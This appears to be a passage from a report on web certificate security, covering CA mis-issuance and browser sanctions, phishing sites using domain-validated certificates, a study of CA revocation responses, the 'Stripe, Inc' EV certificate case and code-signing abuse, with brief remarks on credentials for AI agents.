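The 47-day limit would have helped much less than it appears from these figures, because Fina signed further certificates for 1.1.1.1 on 28 June, 18 July and 26 August. If it had done so on the same dates under a 47-day limit, at least one certificate would still have been valid throughout the 102 days, except for about seven minutes on 18 July. Expiry limits the damage from a single mistake much more than the damage from an issuer that keeps repeating it.

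Unmitigated Risk points out that Google's CA limits certificates for numerical addresses to 10 days, and that Let's Encrypt, a large CA that issues certificates automatically, limits them to about six. The industry's rules don't require limits this short. With a 10-day limit and the same issue dates, at least one certificate would have been valid for about 39 of the 102 days.

Shorter lifetimes mean more frequent renewals, which push website owners to automate. CAs nevertheless supported the change, with 25 issuers voting in favour and none against (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*).

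### How browser makers punish careless issuers

Fina's punishment was mild. Microsoft blocked the individual certificates, and the Croatian supervisor ordered an extra audit by a firm that had not audited Fina before. Fina reported in February 2026 that it had completed the audit and its other corrective steps. Mozilla asked Fina detailed questions and waited about two months for answers. Fina had never been on Mozilla's list of trusted certificate authorities, so Mozilla could not threaten to remove it.

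CAs that depend on Chrome have more to lose. Google says a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of trusting it. On 30 May 2025, it announced that Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary no longer met that standard. Google Chrome's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures, broken commitments to improve and a lack of measurable progress, but doesn't accuse either company of helping an attacker.

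Chrome continued to accept certificates that the two companies had issued by the end of July 2025 and rejected later ones. This was much less disruptive than the sudden removal of DigiNotar, because a website could keep its existing certificate until it expired and then change CA. Chrome dates each certificate by its earliest log timestamp, because a CA could backdate the start date it writes into the certificate.

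Microsoft (2025) applied a similar cut-off to another CA, Entrust, distrusting certificates issued from its roots after 16 April 2025. Microsoft's notice describes the cut-off in terms of the certificate's own start date, which offers less protection against backdating.

Shorter certificate lifetimes will make such sanctions take effect sooner. Under the 47-day limit, the last accepted certificates from a distrusted CA will expire within seven weeks of the cut-off. That should also make it easier for browser makers to act against a large issuer. A gradual phase-out still wouldn't suit a case like DigiNotar's, where the dangerous certificates already existed.

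In 2026, Google discovered that it had been trusting two CAs it had not approved. SECOM, a Japanese issuer, had created a certificate on 9 April 2025 linking one of its newer roots to an older one that Chrome already trusted. Another company, Japan Registry Services, operated two CAs beneath the newer root, and the link made Chrome trust them too. Chrome's rules require advance approval for this. SECOM had contacted Google beforehand but hadn't mentioned the two outside CAs, and Google had replied that no approval form was needed.

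Google's staff found the problem sixteen months later, during a review in August 2026. By then the two CAs had issued almost 54,000 certificates. SECOM found no faults in those certificates and neither revoked them nor stopped the CAs from issuing more. It submitted the missing form, changed its checks, and reported that Google had encouraged it to consider running such CAs itself. SECOM also disclosed a related incident in which it created five CA certificates for another company without Apple's approval.

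### Do the sanctions deter?

A sanction should deter carelessness when $pL > c$, where $c$ is what an issuer saves by being careless, $L$ is what it would lose if browsers distrusted it, and $p$ is the probability that carelessness leads them to do so. $L$ could be most of the business for a company that mainly sells website certificates, but it is much smaller for an organisation like Fina, which has a couple of hundred certificates and isn't in Chrome's root store.

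Some issuers have decided that keeping Chrome's trust isn't worth the effort. Firmaprofesional, a CA whose certificate hierarchy broke a Chrome rule in 2026, said it would accept being phased out on 30 September instead of asking for an exemption or submitting a replacement root.

The probability $p$ is also low for a first offence. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) argues that browser makers rarely act on a single incident, and that CAs lose trust by repeating mistakes and failing to keep promises. This leniency is useful because browser makers depend heavily on CAs' own reports, and CAs would have a strong reason to hide errors if every error led to removal. But it also means a careless CA can expect a warning before it faces serious consequences.

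In 2025, even Microsoft PKI Services, Microsoft's CA, acknowledged that it had failed to revoke a group of certificates within the required five days. Revoking a certificate can break a customer's website immediately, while a CA that revokes late may never be penalized.

Some evidence points the other way. SECOM, which depends on Chrome's trust, filed its first report within 72 hours of Google's message and answered a follow-up question about the number of certificates within days. Fina, which Chrome had never trusted, left questions unanswered for weeks. Two companies are a small sample, and CAs that have become more careful because of the threat of distrust won't appear in incident reports. Still, the comparison suggests that the threat at least makes issuers answer questions.

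Microsoft has since moved closer to the other root programmes. *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation* (Goodley, 2026) proposed requiring CAs to report all incidents publicly from April 2026, but listed a Microsoft-approved set of logs only as a future addition.

### Who could punish an issuer of agent credentials?

Browser makers can discipline CAs because each decides which CAs a very large number of people will trust. That power mostly doesn't extend to agents. A person's browser checks shop.example's certificate, but when Fetcher's agent visits and presents its own certificate, the shop checks it. Chrome's policy explicitly excludes certificates that identify a visitor and leaves websites to decide which ones to accept.

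Browser makers are also separating the two uses. Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* describes Chrome's move towards roots that only authenticate websites. From March 2027, CAs under Chrome's trusted roots may no longer issue website certificates that can also identify a visitor. Microsoft still allows one root to serve both purposes, so it could keep some influence over issuers of agent certificates.

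A single shop that rejected the CA that certifies Fetcher would lose the customers who use Fetcher's agent and have little influence on the CA. A company that makes the decision for thousands of shops, such as a payment network or a service that filters web traffic, could credibly threaten to reject a CA. But it might also run agents or sell credentials itself, which would give it a reason to be lenient with its own issuer and strict with competitors. Google and Microsoft already have this conflict of interest on the web, since each runs both a root store and a CA. Public logs and incident reports make favouritism easier for outsiders to spot, though they don't prevent it.

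Some proposals for agent registries include transparency logs. Fina's case suggests that these will be reliable only if relying parties reject credentials that aren't in them. Operators would also need a better way to read the logs than Cloudflare had. If an operator starts thousands of agent instances a day, a fraudulent credential could go unnoticed among its legitimate ones. Staff couldn't review that many entries by hand, but a program could compare each entry with a list of the credentials the operator had ordered. DigiNotar discovered its breach through a test of this kind, after someone had repaired the test.

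Even a strong authority of this sort would only enforce the accuracy of the names in certificates. Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock lost Chrome's trust over their own conduct as issuers, not over how their customers used the certificates. A CA that correctly certifies fetcher.example has done its job, whatever Fetcher does with its agents.

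## Phishing sites with valid domain-validated certificates

Phishing is fraud in which a criminal builds a fake website, usually a copy of a login page, and tricks people into typing passwords or card numbers into it. Most phishing sites now have valid certificates. The criminals request a certificate for a domain they control, and the CA checks that they control it and issues the certificate. They don't have to break into a CA, as DigiNotar's intruder did, or hope for a mistake like Fina's.

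### How a phisher gets a certificate

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem*, give the example of pyp-al.com, a near-copy of PayPal's address that a phisher used in a real attack. Getting a DV certificate for such a name involves no lie to the CA:

1. The phisher registers the domain, which nobody else owns.
2. A program on the phisher's server asks an automated CA for a certificate. Let's Encrypt, the best known of these, charges nothing.
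3. The program passes the CA's usual test of control over the domain.
4. The CA logs and signs the certificate, and the program installs it.
5. The phisher uploads a copy of PayPal's login page and starts sending out links.

The browser correctly verifies that the server's key belongs to pyp-al.com. The certificate names the right domain, unlike DigiNotar's Google certificate, but the user mistakes that domain for PayPal's. The encryption also works, but it only protects the password from third parties, and the criminal running the site still receives it.

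A phishing site's domain doesn't have to resemble the brand's name. Whoever controls casaecologica.cl can create any address that ends in it. In 2017, Netcraft, a British internet security company, found a phishing site at update.wellsfargo.com.casaecologica.cl. A phone may show only part of an address that long.

Criminals can also hack a website that already has a certificate, or put their page on a free hosting service that supplies one. But they mostly register their own domains. In *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025), Interisle counted more than 1.5 million domain names used in phishing attacks between May 2024 and April 2025, and judged that criminals had registered 77% of them for phishing. The largest issuers still certify such domains. In August 2026, researchers found suspected phishing domains that imitated WhatsApp and Instagram and had certificates from Let's Encrypt, Google and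 Amazon, according to eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* (2026).

### From under 5% to nearly all

HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, requires a certificate. Ten years ago few phishers used it. The security company PhishLabs, now part of Fortra, tracked phishers' use of HTTPS for the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. The early figures below come from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2018*, CircleID and Trend Micro's *HTTPS Protocol Now Used in 58% of Phishing Websites*. The 2021 figures come from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* and *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2021*.

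| Period | Share of phishing sites using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| End of 2016 | Under 5% |
| July–September 2017 | 25% |
| April–June 2018 | 35% |
| July–September 2018 | 49% |
| January–March 2019 | 58% |
| January–March 2021 | 83% |
| April–June 2021 | 82% |

An undated Fortra page gives the same 82% and adds that 90.5% of the certificates were domain-validated. Both figures are from April to June 2021. APWG's report for that quarter also gives 82%, rounds the other figure to 90%, and mentions the same two exceptions, both hacked legitimate sites with EV certificates.

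The newest figure comes from Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 Phishing and Initial Access Report* (2026), which found that 95.2% of the phishing attempts the company blocked in 2025, about 1.2 billion of them, came over encrypted connections. Zscaler counts attempts in its customers' traffic, so a phishing page that a thousand people try to open counts a thousand times. PhishLabs counted sites, so the two figures don't show that the share of sites rose from 82% to 95%.

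Transparency logs gave an early sign of the change. The SSL Store's *PayPal Phishing Certificates Far More Prevalent Than Previously Thought* reported in 2017 that Let's Encrypt had issued 15,270 certificates with "PayPal" in the name between March 2016 and early March 2017, more than 5,000 of them in February alone. In a random sample of 1,000 checked by hand, 96.7% were classed as phishing, which implies about 14,766 across the full set. A narrower search, published earlier the same month, had found only 988.

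The same search found only 461 suspicious "PayPal" certificates from all other CAs combined. The true number was probably higher, because logging was still optional and many of those CAs didn't do it. Netcraft's *Let's Encrypt and Comodo issue thousands of certificates for phishing* examined phishing sites directly and found that, of 19,700 sites with valid certificates that Netcraft blocked completely in the first quarter of 2017, 61% had certificates from Let's Encrypt and 36% from Comodo. The SSL Store resells certificates from Let's Encrypt's competitors, but its author, Lynch (2017), told a Mozilla mailing list that Let's Encrypt had broken no issuance rule, so these certificates were not mis-issued.

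### How much HTTPS said about a site

People used to take HTTPS as a sign that a website was honest. No certificate of this kind has ever vouched for honesty, but in 2016 the habit worked better than it deserved to, because most phishers didn't have certificates. Bayes' theorem shows how much better:

$$\frac{P(\text{phishing}\mid\text{HTTPS})}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid\text{HTTPS})}=\frac{P(\text{phishing})}{P(\text{legitimate})}\times\frac{P(\text{HTTPS}\mid\text{phishing})}{P(\text{HTTPS}\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

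The first fraction on the right is the prior odds that a site is a phishing site, before anyone looks at the connection. The second is the likelihood ratio. If phishing sites are much less likely than legitimate ones to use HTTPS, the ratio is well below 1 and seeing HTTPS lowers the odds of phishing. If both kinds of site use it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

At most 5% of phishing sites used HTTPS in 2016. APWG puts the HTTPS share of pages loaded in Firefox at 45% at the end of 2016 and about two-thirds a year later. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives current HTTPS shares of 97% to more than 99% for public sites in Chrome, depending on the operating system. The calculation uses the 98% for Windows and Zscaler's 95.2%. The two starting probabilities are invented. One in a hundred might suit a link on an ordinary web page, and one in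 two might suit a link in a message that already looks suspicious.

| | Phishing with HTTPS | Legitimate with HTTPS | Likelihood ratio | Probability of phishing, starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 5% | 45% | 0.11 | 0.11% | 10% |
| Late 2017 | 25% | 67% | 0.37 | 0.38% | 27% |
| 2025 | 95.2% | 98% | 0.97 | 0.97% | 49% |

In 2016, seeing HTTPS on a site cut the odds that it was a phishing site by a factor of nine. Now it cuts them by about 3%, which is less than the uncertainty in the inputs. The share of page loads that use HTTPS only approximates the share of legitimate sites that do, because popular sites get more weight, and the rows mix two browsers and two ways of counting phishing. But no plausible correction for these problems would raise the current reduction to a factor of nine.

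More phishers obtained DV certificates in those years, though what the certificates establish did not change. Money was probably not the main obstacle before, since Kim and colleagues list a Comodo certificate at $99 from the company and $8.95 from a reseller. Automation also removed the effort of getting one. Browsers then gave phishers another reason to switch to HTTPS by warning people about pages without it. Netcraft predicted this switch in 2017, when Chrome and Firefox began to put warnings on unencrypted password forms.

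The absence of HTTPS has meanwhile become a slightly stronger sign of phishing. In the 2025 figures, 4.8% of phishing attempts and 2% of legitimate page loads lack it, a ratio of 2.4, compared with about 1.7 in 2016. The 2025 ratio is fragile, because it would fall to 1.6 if 3% of legitimate page loads lacked HTTPS and rise to 4.8 if 1% did. The increase does fit browser makers' shift from marking encrypted pages as secure to warning about unencrypted ones.

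### The padlock

Browsers had marked encrypted pages with a padlock since the 1990s, and for a while Chrome also displayed the word "Secure" next to it. Netcraft pointed out that a drop-down menu explained that "Secure" meant the connection was private, but that many people would miss the distinction between a private connection and a trustworthy site.

Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark at Google surveyed 1,880 people for *It builds trust with the customers* and found that 89% had misconceptions about what the padlock meant. However, only 23% to 44% referred to it when asked to judge whether a site was trustworthy. Many of those who misread the padlock may therefore not have been relying on it, so it may not have deceived every phishing victim.

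Google announced the padlock's removal on 2 May 2023 in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon*. HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117* quotes Google as saying that the misunderstanding of the padlock was "not harmless", because nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and so displayed it. Chrome 117, due that September, would replace the padlock on computers and Android phones with a "tune" icon, which people associate with settings. According to The SSL Store's *Google to Replace the Padlock Icon in Chrome Version 117*, Chrome would drop the padlock on iPhones without replacing it. Pages without HTTPS would keep their "Not Secure" label. Thompson and colleagues announced in 2025 that Chrome would ask for permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS, starting with version 154, planned for October 2026.

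### Twenty certificates for fake login pages

Kim and colleagues tried to find out what CAs do about phishing, both by studying real attacks and by posing as phishers themselves.

The study started with 8.81 million phishing addresses that APWG's members had reported between January 2015 and June 2020. These contained 1.68 million different hostnames (the part of a web address that names the site). The transparency logs held certificates for 48.6% of the hostnames, and the hostnames with certificates accounted for 66.7% of the addresses.

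From January to July 2020, the researchers also analysed a large online financial company's web traffic for signs that a phishing attack had worked, such as a known customer's browser arriving at the real site straight from a phishing page. HTTPS sites accounted for 85.1% of the successful campaigns and 43 of the 50 busiest phishing domains.

Kim and colleagues conclude that HTTPS makes phishing more effective. To establish that from the 85.1% figure, we would also need to know what share of all campaigns against the company, successful or not, used HTTPS. In their data, 72.7% of phishing hostnames used HTTPS in 2019. If the same share of attacks on this company used it, HTTPS campaigns succeeded about 2.1 times as often as the rest. If the share was 83%, PhishLabs' figure for early 2021, they succeeded only about 1.2 times as often. Skilled phishers may also be more likely both to use HTTPS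 and to succeed for other reasons.

The experiment, run in autumn 2019, gives clearer results. The researchers obtained 20 DV certificates, two from each of seven CAs and three resellers, for randomly generated domain names. On each domain they put a copy of a financial company's login page, at an address nobody would find by accident and with a form that sent no data. They then reported one certificate from each pair to its issuer and the other only to Google Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous sites that browsers use to warn users. This tested whether issuers would consult the list. The researchers checked the certificates again more than eleven months later.

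| Issuer | Certificates reported to the issuer | Certificates reported only to Safe Browsing |
|---|---|---|
| RapidSSL and GeoTrust, both part of DigiCert, and two resellers | Revoked all four in about a day | Revoked none |
| GlobalSign | Revoked after 17 days | Revoked after 17 days |
| Comodo, its partner cPanel and one reseller | Said they were investigating; revoked none of three | Revoked none |
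| Let's Encrypt | Said its policy did not allow it to revoke | Did not revoke |
| Go Daddy | Did not reply or revoke | Did not revoke |

Issuers revoked five of the ten certificates reported to them and one of the other ten. After 44 hours, GlobalSign's investigators replied that the site had violated nothing. A week later, the company told the supposed phishers that third parties had complained about both certificates, gave them 24 hours to respond, and eventually revoked both. Let's Encrypt's reply is hard to reconcile with its own written rules, which allowed it to revoke certificates used for phishing.

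Industry rules require CAs to keep a database of certificates they have revoked or refused because of suspected fraud, and to use it to identify later suspicious requests. Kim and colleagues also tested whether CAs do this, by applying for new certificates with the public keys from their own revoked ones. RapidSSL, GeoTrust and GlobalSign issued new certificates, as did Let's Encrypt, whose earlier certificate the researchers had revoked themselves.

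Then they registered pyp-al.com, which had become available again, and asked all ten sellers for a certificate. Safe Browsing already listed the domain, and the rules require CAs to take extra steps to verify high-risk requests. All ten checked only that the applicant controlled the domain, asked no questions, and issued the certificate.

The CA could reasonably have questioned the application, but the applicants were academics who did not intend to steal from anyone. The domain's history was good evidence about its previous owner but weaker evidence about the new one. A CA that refused every domain with a bad history would stop some criminals, but also some people who had bought a domain without knowing its history.

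CAs treated real phishing certificates much as they had treated the experimental ones. Kim and colleagues examined 3.4 million, after excluding those that belonged to hosting services, popular sites or Cloudflare. Let's Encrypt and cPanel had issued 91.6% of them. CAs had revoked 1.15% of the roughly 252,000 unexpired certificates. Let's Encrypt had revoked 17 out of about 131,000. Go Daddy had ignored the researchers' report, but it accounted for 1,780 of the 2,895 revocations and had revoked 19% of its unexpired phishing certificates. A single test report is therefore a poor guide to how an issuer usually behaves.

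Response time matters because phishing sites don't last long. Kim and colleagues cite an older estimate of about 62 hours. DigiCert's one-day response could protect some victims, but GlobalSign's 17-day response would usually come too late. Shorter certificate lifetimes also do little against phishing, because even the coming 47-day limit is many times longer than a typical attack.

### Should certificate authorities refuse phishers?

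Let's Encrypt had explained its position before it issued its first certificate to the public. Aas (2015), in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, wrote as head of the organisation behind it that a DV certificate ties a key to a domain and "says nothing else about a site's content or who runs it". He gave several reasons why CAs should not try to police content:

- CAs can't see enough. They don't crawl the web as Google and Microsoft do, so the best they can do is ask those companies.
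- Certificates are too slow and too blunt. A site's content can change much faster than a CA can issue or revoke, and a single bad page may sit on an otherwise legitimate site.
- A phisher whom one CA turns away can go to another. Only the laxest issuer's standards count.
- Once every site needs a certificate, refusing one amounts to censorship, and a mistaken refusal can take an innocent site offline.

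Let's Encrypt agreed to check each domain against Safe Browsing before issuing a certificate, "at least for the time being", because many people were uncomfortable with CAs doing nothing. It stopped checking on 10 January 2019.

Netcraft had argued in 2017 that this check couldn't work anyway, because an automated CA usually issues the certificate before the phisher has uploaded the fake page, so Safe Browsing has nothing to detect yet. But unlike Aas, Netcraft concluded that CAs could foresee much of the abuse from the name alone and block it automatically. A CA is better placed to do this than the company that sells the domain, because that company sees only casaecologica.cl when the customer registers it, while the CA also sees the update.wellsfargo.com in front of it.

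Netcraft sells a program that scores hostnames from 0 to 10 by how likely they are to be used for impersonation. Of the 19,700 phishing hostnames it had blocked completely, 72.5% scored above 5, compared with 7% of a random sample of 10,000 hostnames from DV certificates. The likelihood ratio is about 10, which makes a high score roughly as informative as HTTPS was in 2016 and far more informative than HTTPS is now. A high score is still not enough to justify automatic refusal. If one request in a hundred comes from a phisher, a score above 5 raises the probability to about 9.5%, so roughly nine in ten refusals would be of innocent requesters. A cut-off of 7 is hardly better, catching 49% of the phishing names and flagging 4.4% of the random ones. The true error rate would be somewhat lower, since the random sample must have contained some phishing names.

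The score also misses phishing sites with bland names. Kim and colleagues compared phishing hostnames with 1,345 well-known brands and found that only 14.3% of the hostnames imitated one. Their test was stricter than Netcraft's, and Netcraft scored only sites it had blocked completely, excluding about 27,800 that it had blocked only in part. A name check would therefore catch less phishing than the 72.5% suggests, though it could catch the most blatant cases.

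"PayPal" was the best candidate for such a rule. The SSL Store's *A Call To Let's Encrypt* asked for a ban on that one word, but conceded that banning a list of popular brands would hurt legitimate users. Blocking "Google", for example, would affect firms that help websites rank in its search results. Going by the later sample, a ban on "PayPal" would have stopped about 14,766 phishing certificates and 504 legitimate ones. Helme, a security researcher who defended Let's Encrypt, asked whether PayPal now owned that string of letters. He also pointed out that someone with a wildcard certificate for \*.secure-login.com could get round the ban by creating paypal.secure-login.com without asking the CA again. The SSL Store's second article acknowledged many good rebuttals and said that other solutions might be viable.

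Aas's point about shopping around has held up well, since ten out of ten sellers issued a certificate for pyp-al.com. That is a reason for browser makers to use their power to require the same check of every CA, but a common rule would make the censorship problem worse. The owner of a wrongly refused site couldn't get a certificate from another CA, and browsers would warn visitors away from the site. A name check is easier to defend if it leads to a delay and a question, but somebody has to read the answers, and a free automated CA has no staff for that.

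Blocking the page in the browser avoids most of these problems. Safe Browsing can act on what the page contains, block one page instead of a whole site, and reverse an error without anyone replacing a certificate. But as Helme noted, people lose their passwords between the time a page goes online and the time somebody reports it.

### Phishing that leaves no entry in the logs

Transparency logs can shorten that delay. They list new certificates almost immediately, so a program can search them for suspicious names before the first victim arrives. This only works if the phisher needs a new certificate. A free hosting platform may use one wildcard certificate for all its customers' sites, in which case a phishing page hosted there needs no new certificate and creates no log entry.

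In *Phishing in the Noise*, Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta (2026) studied how well log-based detection works for sites on free hosts. They compared phishing and harmless sites on free hosts with phishing sites elsewhere and with popular legitimate sites, using features of the certificates, log entries and addresses. Many features that looked like signs of phishing turned out to be signs of free hosting. They measured each association with $\eta$, which runs from 0 to 1. It reached 0.54 for the feature most strongly linked to free hosting, the number of subdomain levels in the address, and 0.31 for the feature most strongly linked to phishing, the certificate's validity period. Squaring these values gives the share of each feature's variation that the distinction accounts for, about 29% and 10%.

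A detector trained on a mixture of sites could therefore score well by recognising cheap hosting, but fail on a platform where harmless sites use the same hosting. Nowak and colleagues tested two existing detection systems on free-hosting sites alone and found that they could not apply them there unchanged.

AI tools that build a website from a written description may make this gap more important. Zscaler identified 413,524 sites made with such tools and classified about 9% of them as malicious. If the tool's maker also hosts the site, the person who wrote the description may never deal with a CA.

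### Cheap names and AI agents

If a certificate ties an agent's key to a domain with no further checks, a criminal could get one as easily as a certificate for pyp-al.com. Someone who wants to pass for Fetcher could register fetcher-agents.example and sign every request correctly.

Unlike a hurried person reading an address, a shop's software can compare the name character by character with a list of operators it already knows, so fetcher-agents.example will not match fetcher.example. Ana's agent can check websites the same way and refuse to enter her PayPal password anywhere except on PayPal's exact domain. That protection fails if the agent takes the "correct" domain from the message that contained the link.

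An exact list doesn't help with a name the shop has never seen, so the shop has to rely on how the holder behaves over time. A stable key makes it possible to keep that record. Kim and colleagues found one public key on certificates for 182 phishing domains, which suggests that one person or group was behind all of them. But key reuse among phishers fell to roughly 10% after 2017, and Interisle found that criminals had acquired 37% of phishing domains through services that sell names in bulk. A criminal can escape a bad record by buying a new name. The shop could give every new name a low spending limit or access to fewer pages until it has a history, though this would also restrict honest newcomers.

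If established companies are the first to sign their agents' requests, signed traffic will look safer than unsigned traffic for a while, as HTTPS sites did in 2016. A shop's fraud filter trained on data from that period would keep treating signed requests as safer after criminals began signing theirs, unless someone regularly measured how many abusive requests were signed.

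## Extended validation and code signing as tests of stricter vetting

A phisher who loses one domain can cheaply buy another. A legal identity should be harder to replace, so a natural remedy is for issuers to check which person or company is behind a key before certifying it. Certificate authorities do this for extended validation (EV) certificates, which let browsers show a company's verified name. They do something similar for code signing, where the operating system checks a publisher's certificate before running a program.

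### The other "Stripe, Inc"

For an EV certificate, the CA checks the applicant's legal registration as well as its control of the domain. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes a process that takes days or weeks and costs more than a domain check. Browsers used to display the company's name and country beside the web address. Customers were supposed to notice if their bank's name was missing beside the address of a fake login page.

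But US states keep separate company registers, so companies in different states can have the same name. In 2017, a blogger called Ian Carroll registered "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it from Comodo. Most people who know the name would think of the payments company, which is incorporated in Delaware. In a passage quoted by Bramus (2018) in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, Carroll says he spent $100 on the company, $77 on the certificate and less than an hour on the work. Comodo issued the certificate about 48 hours after he formed the company.

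Safari made the trick more dangerous because it displayed the company's name instead of the address. Willison (2017, *12th December 2017*) quotes Carroll's warning that an attacker would not need a convincing domain.

Nothing in the certificate was false. The company existed, Carroll controlled it, and the certificate listed its jurisdiction as Kentucky. Browsers left out the state, so the two companies looked the same on screen. Searching Kentucky's register might not help a suspicious visitor now, because the payments company has registered there too. The Kentucky Secretary of State's *Annual Report* (2024) lists the payments company with a formation date of 28 September 2018. A program that already had the right company's registration number could tell the two apart by checking the number in the certificate.

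### Was the certificate misleading?

Comodo revoked Carroll's certificate in March 2018. Go Daddy then issued one to the same company and had revoked it by 12 April. *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky* (Hardeman, 2018) started an argument about the case on a Mozilla mailing list. Industry rules required a CA to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if it found the information in it "inaccurate or misleading", but everyone agreed that the information in this case was accurate.

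Wayne Thayer of Mozilla argued that Carroll's certificate was misleading, since the whole discussion was about how EV information could mislead people. Eric Mill replied that the certificate correctly described Carroll's company and that the CAs had censored a lawful website about EV's weaknesses. Ryan Sleevi asked whether Apple Computer's name misled customers of Apple Records. Hardeman thought a name should go to whichever company most people associate with it. He also wanted EV certificates to signal a "commitment of legitimate intent", and CAs to police how their customers used them.

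Comodo had already tried to judge Carroll's intent and reached two different conclusions. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) explains that an employee revoked the certificate because Carroll had chosen the name for its potential to confuse, and had posted a picture of what appeared to be a copy of Stripe's website next to the original. Senior managers reviewed the same facts and decided that he had made no known attempt to deceive anyone. They apologised and offered him a new certificate.

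### Whether people noticed the company's name

Thompson and colleagues, all at Google, tested whether seeing the company's name affected what people did. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the EV indicator from a random 1% of users and kept showing it to a control group of the same size, with millions of browsers in each group. On EV sites, the first group saw only a padlock, as they would on a perfect copy of the site with a cheaper certificate. If they relied on the company's name, some of them should have left or refused to enter their details.

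| Behaviour on EV sites | Indicator shown | Indicator hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, relative to page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits ended by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Downloads started, relative to page visits | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Page Info panel opened, relative to page visits | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Of these differences, only the last was statistically significant. For forms, the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 0.3 percentage points. The researchers also looked at the 20 most visited EV sites separately. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found one site with fewer visits when Chrome hid the indicator, an average of 14.3 per user instead of 18.6.

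The experiment used genuine sites with correct addresses, so it could not show whether a missing company name would prompt someone to look more closely at a fake site with an odd address.

Thompson and colleagues tested something closer to Carroll's attack in a separate survey. They showed 592 people in the US a PayPal login page and 650 people in the UK an HSBC one. Some saw the right country code beside the company's name, some saw none, and others saw the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. At most 8% in any group mentioned that the code looked strange, and one who did notice wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

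Chrome moved the company's name into the Page Info panel in version 77, which Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* dates to 10 September 2019. Firefox planned to follow in October, and Safari had dropped the name the year before. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explained the change by citing the research, the space the indicator took up, and the confusing company names it could display. In the experiment, people without the indicator opened the panel on about one page visit in 5,000, so very few people would now see the name.

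Hardeman argued in EV's defence that nobody had shown a case of someone being harmed by relying on the indicator. EV certificates were rare on phishing sites. But if customers don't react when the company's name is missing, a phisher gains little by buying an EV certificate, so the rarity is weak evidence that vetting kept criminals out.

### How Windows checks signed software

With code signing, software does the checking, so the result doesn't depend on whether anyone glances at the address bar. The stakes are also higher, because a signed program acts on the victim's own computer, as an AI agent might. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, describe the process on Windows:

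1. A developer proves its identity to a CA and receives a code-signing certificate.
2. The developer computes a hash of the finished program and signs it with the private key.
3. A separate timestamp authority can add a signed record of when this happened.
4. The developer distributes the program with the signature and certificate attached.
5. Windows checks that the hash still matches and that the certificate leads to a trusted root. If so, it presents the file as coming from a verified developer; otherwise it warns the user.

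These checks establish who signed the program and that nobody has altered it since. They don't establish what the program does.

The timestamp exists because people install software long after its developer signed it. A signature made while the certificate was valid remains good after the certificate expires, so a short lifetime doesn't disable malware that a criminal has already signed. Only revocation does, and the CA must choose its effective date. Files signed before that date stay valid. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,354 revoked certificates and found that CAs had set the date too late for 322 of them, which left 2,792 malicious files with valid signatures.

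Sometimes the CA can't revoke a certificate at all. For Windows, a revocation notice normally needs a signature from the intermediate certificate that issued the developer's certificate. Once that intermediate expires, the CA may have to destroy the intermediate's key, and then it can't sign the notice. Zhao and colleagues call such unrevocable certificates "ghost certificates", and found that 3,789 of 9,725 unrevoked certificates used for malware met the conditions for being one.

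### Stolen keys and false companies

A criminal can get a valid signature by stealing a legitimate publisher's key or by obtaining a certificate under a false identity. Better vetting might stop the second method, but it can't stop the first, because the certificate authority vetted the right company and somebody else is using its key.

In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras made the first systematic measurement of signed malware. They found 325 signed samples among more than 150,000 pieces of malware. Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software* reports that 189 had valid signatures and 136 had malformed ones. A criminal can make a malformed signature by copying one from another program. Windows detects that the copied signature doesn't match the program, but Kim and colleagues found that antivirus programs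 often skip files that carry signatures.

Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018) studied four leading underground sellers of code-signing certificates in *Issued for Abuse*. According to slides on the research, OWASP's *Black Market of Code signings certs*, the certificates appeared to come directly from CAs and supply was reliable. The researchers hypothesized that the sellers used shell companies or impersonated real ones.

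Zhao and colleagues had far more data, with 11,797 certificates from trusted CAs that criminals had used to sign malware.

| How the criminal got the certificate or key | Certificates | Malware files | Average days from signing to first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stole a publisher's key | 238 | 7,010 | 66 |
| Used a real company's identity | 184 | 2,933 | 25 |
| Invented a company | 114 | 1,071 | 39 |
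| Unknown | 11,261 | 217,469 | Not given |

CAs issued 56% of the 536 classified certificates to applicants using a borrowed or invented identity. That share is uncertain, because the classification depends on the reasons CAs publish when they revoke certificates, and the method is unknown for 95% of the certificates. The study also counted a company as invented only if it was missing from a large database of company registrations. A criminal who registered a shell company, as Carroll did, would therefore appear in the second row. The study may also have counted some real companies as invented, since the database lacked about a tenth of the real companies in a small check.

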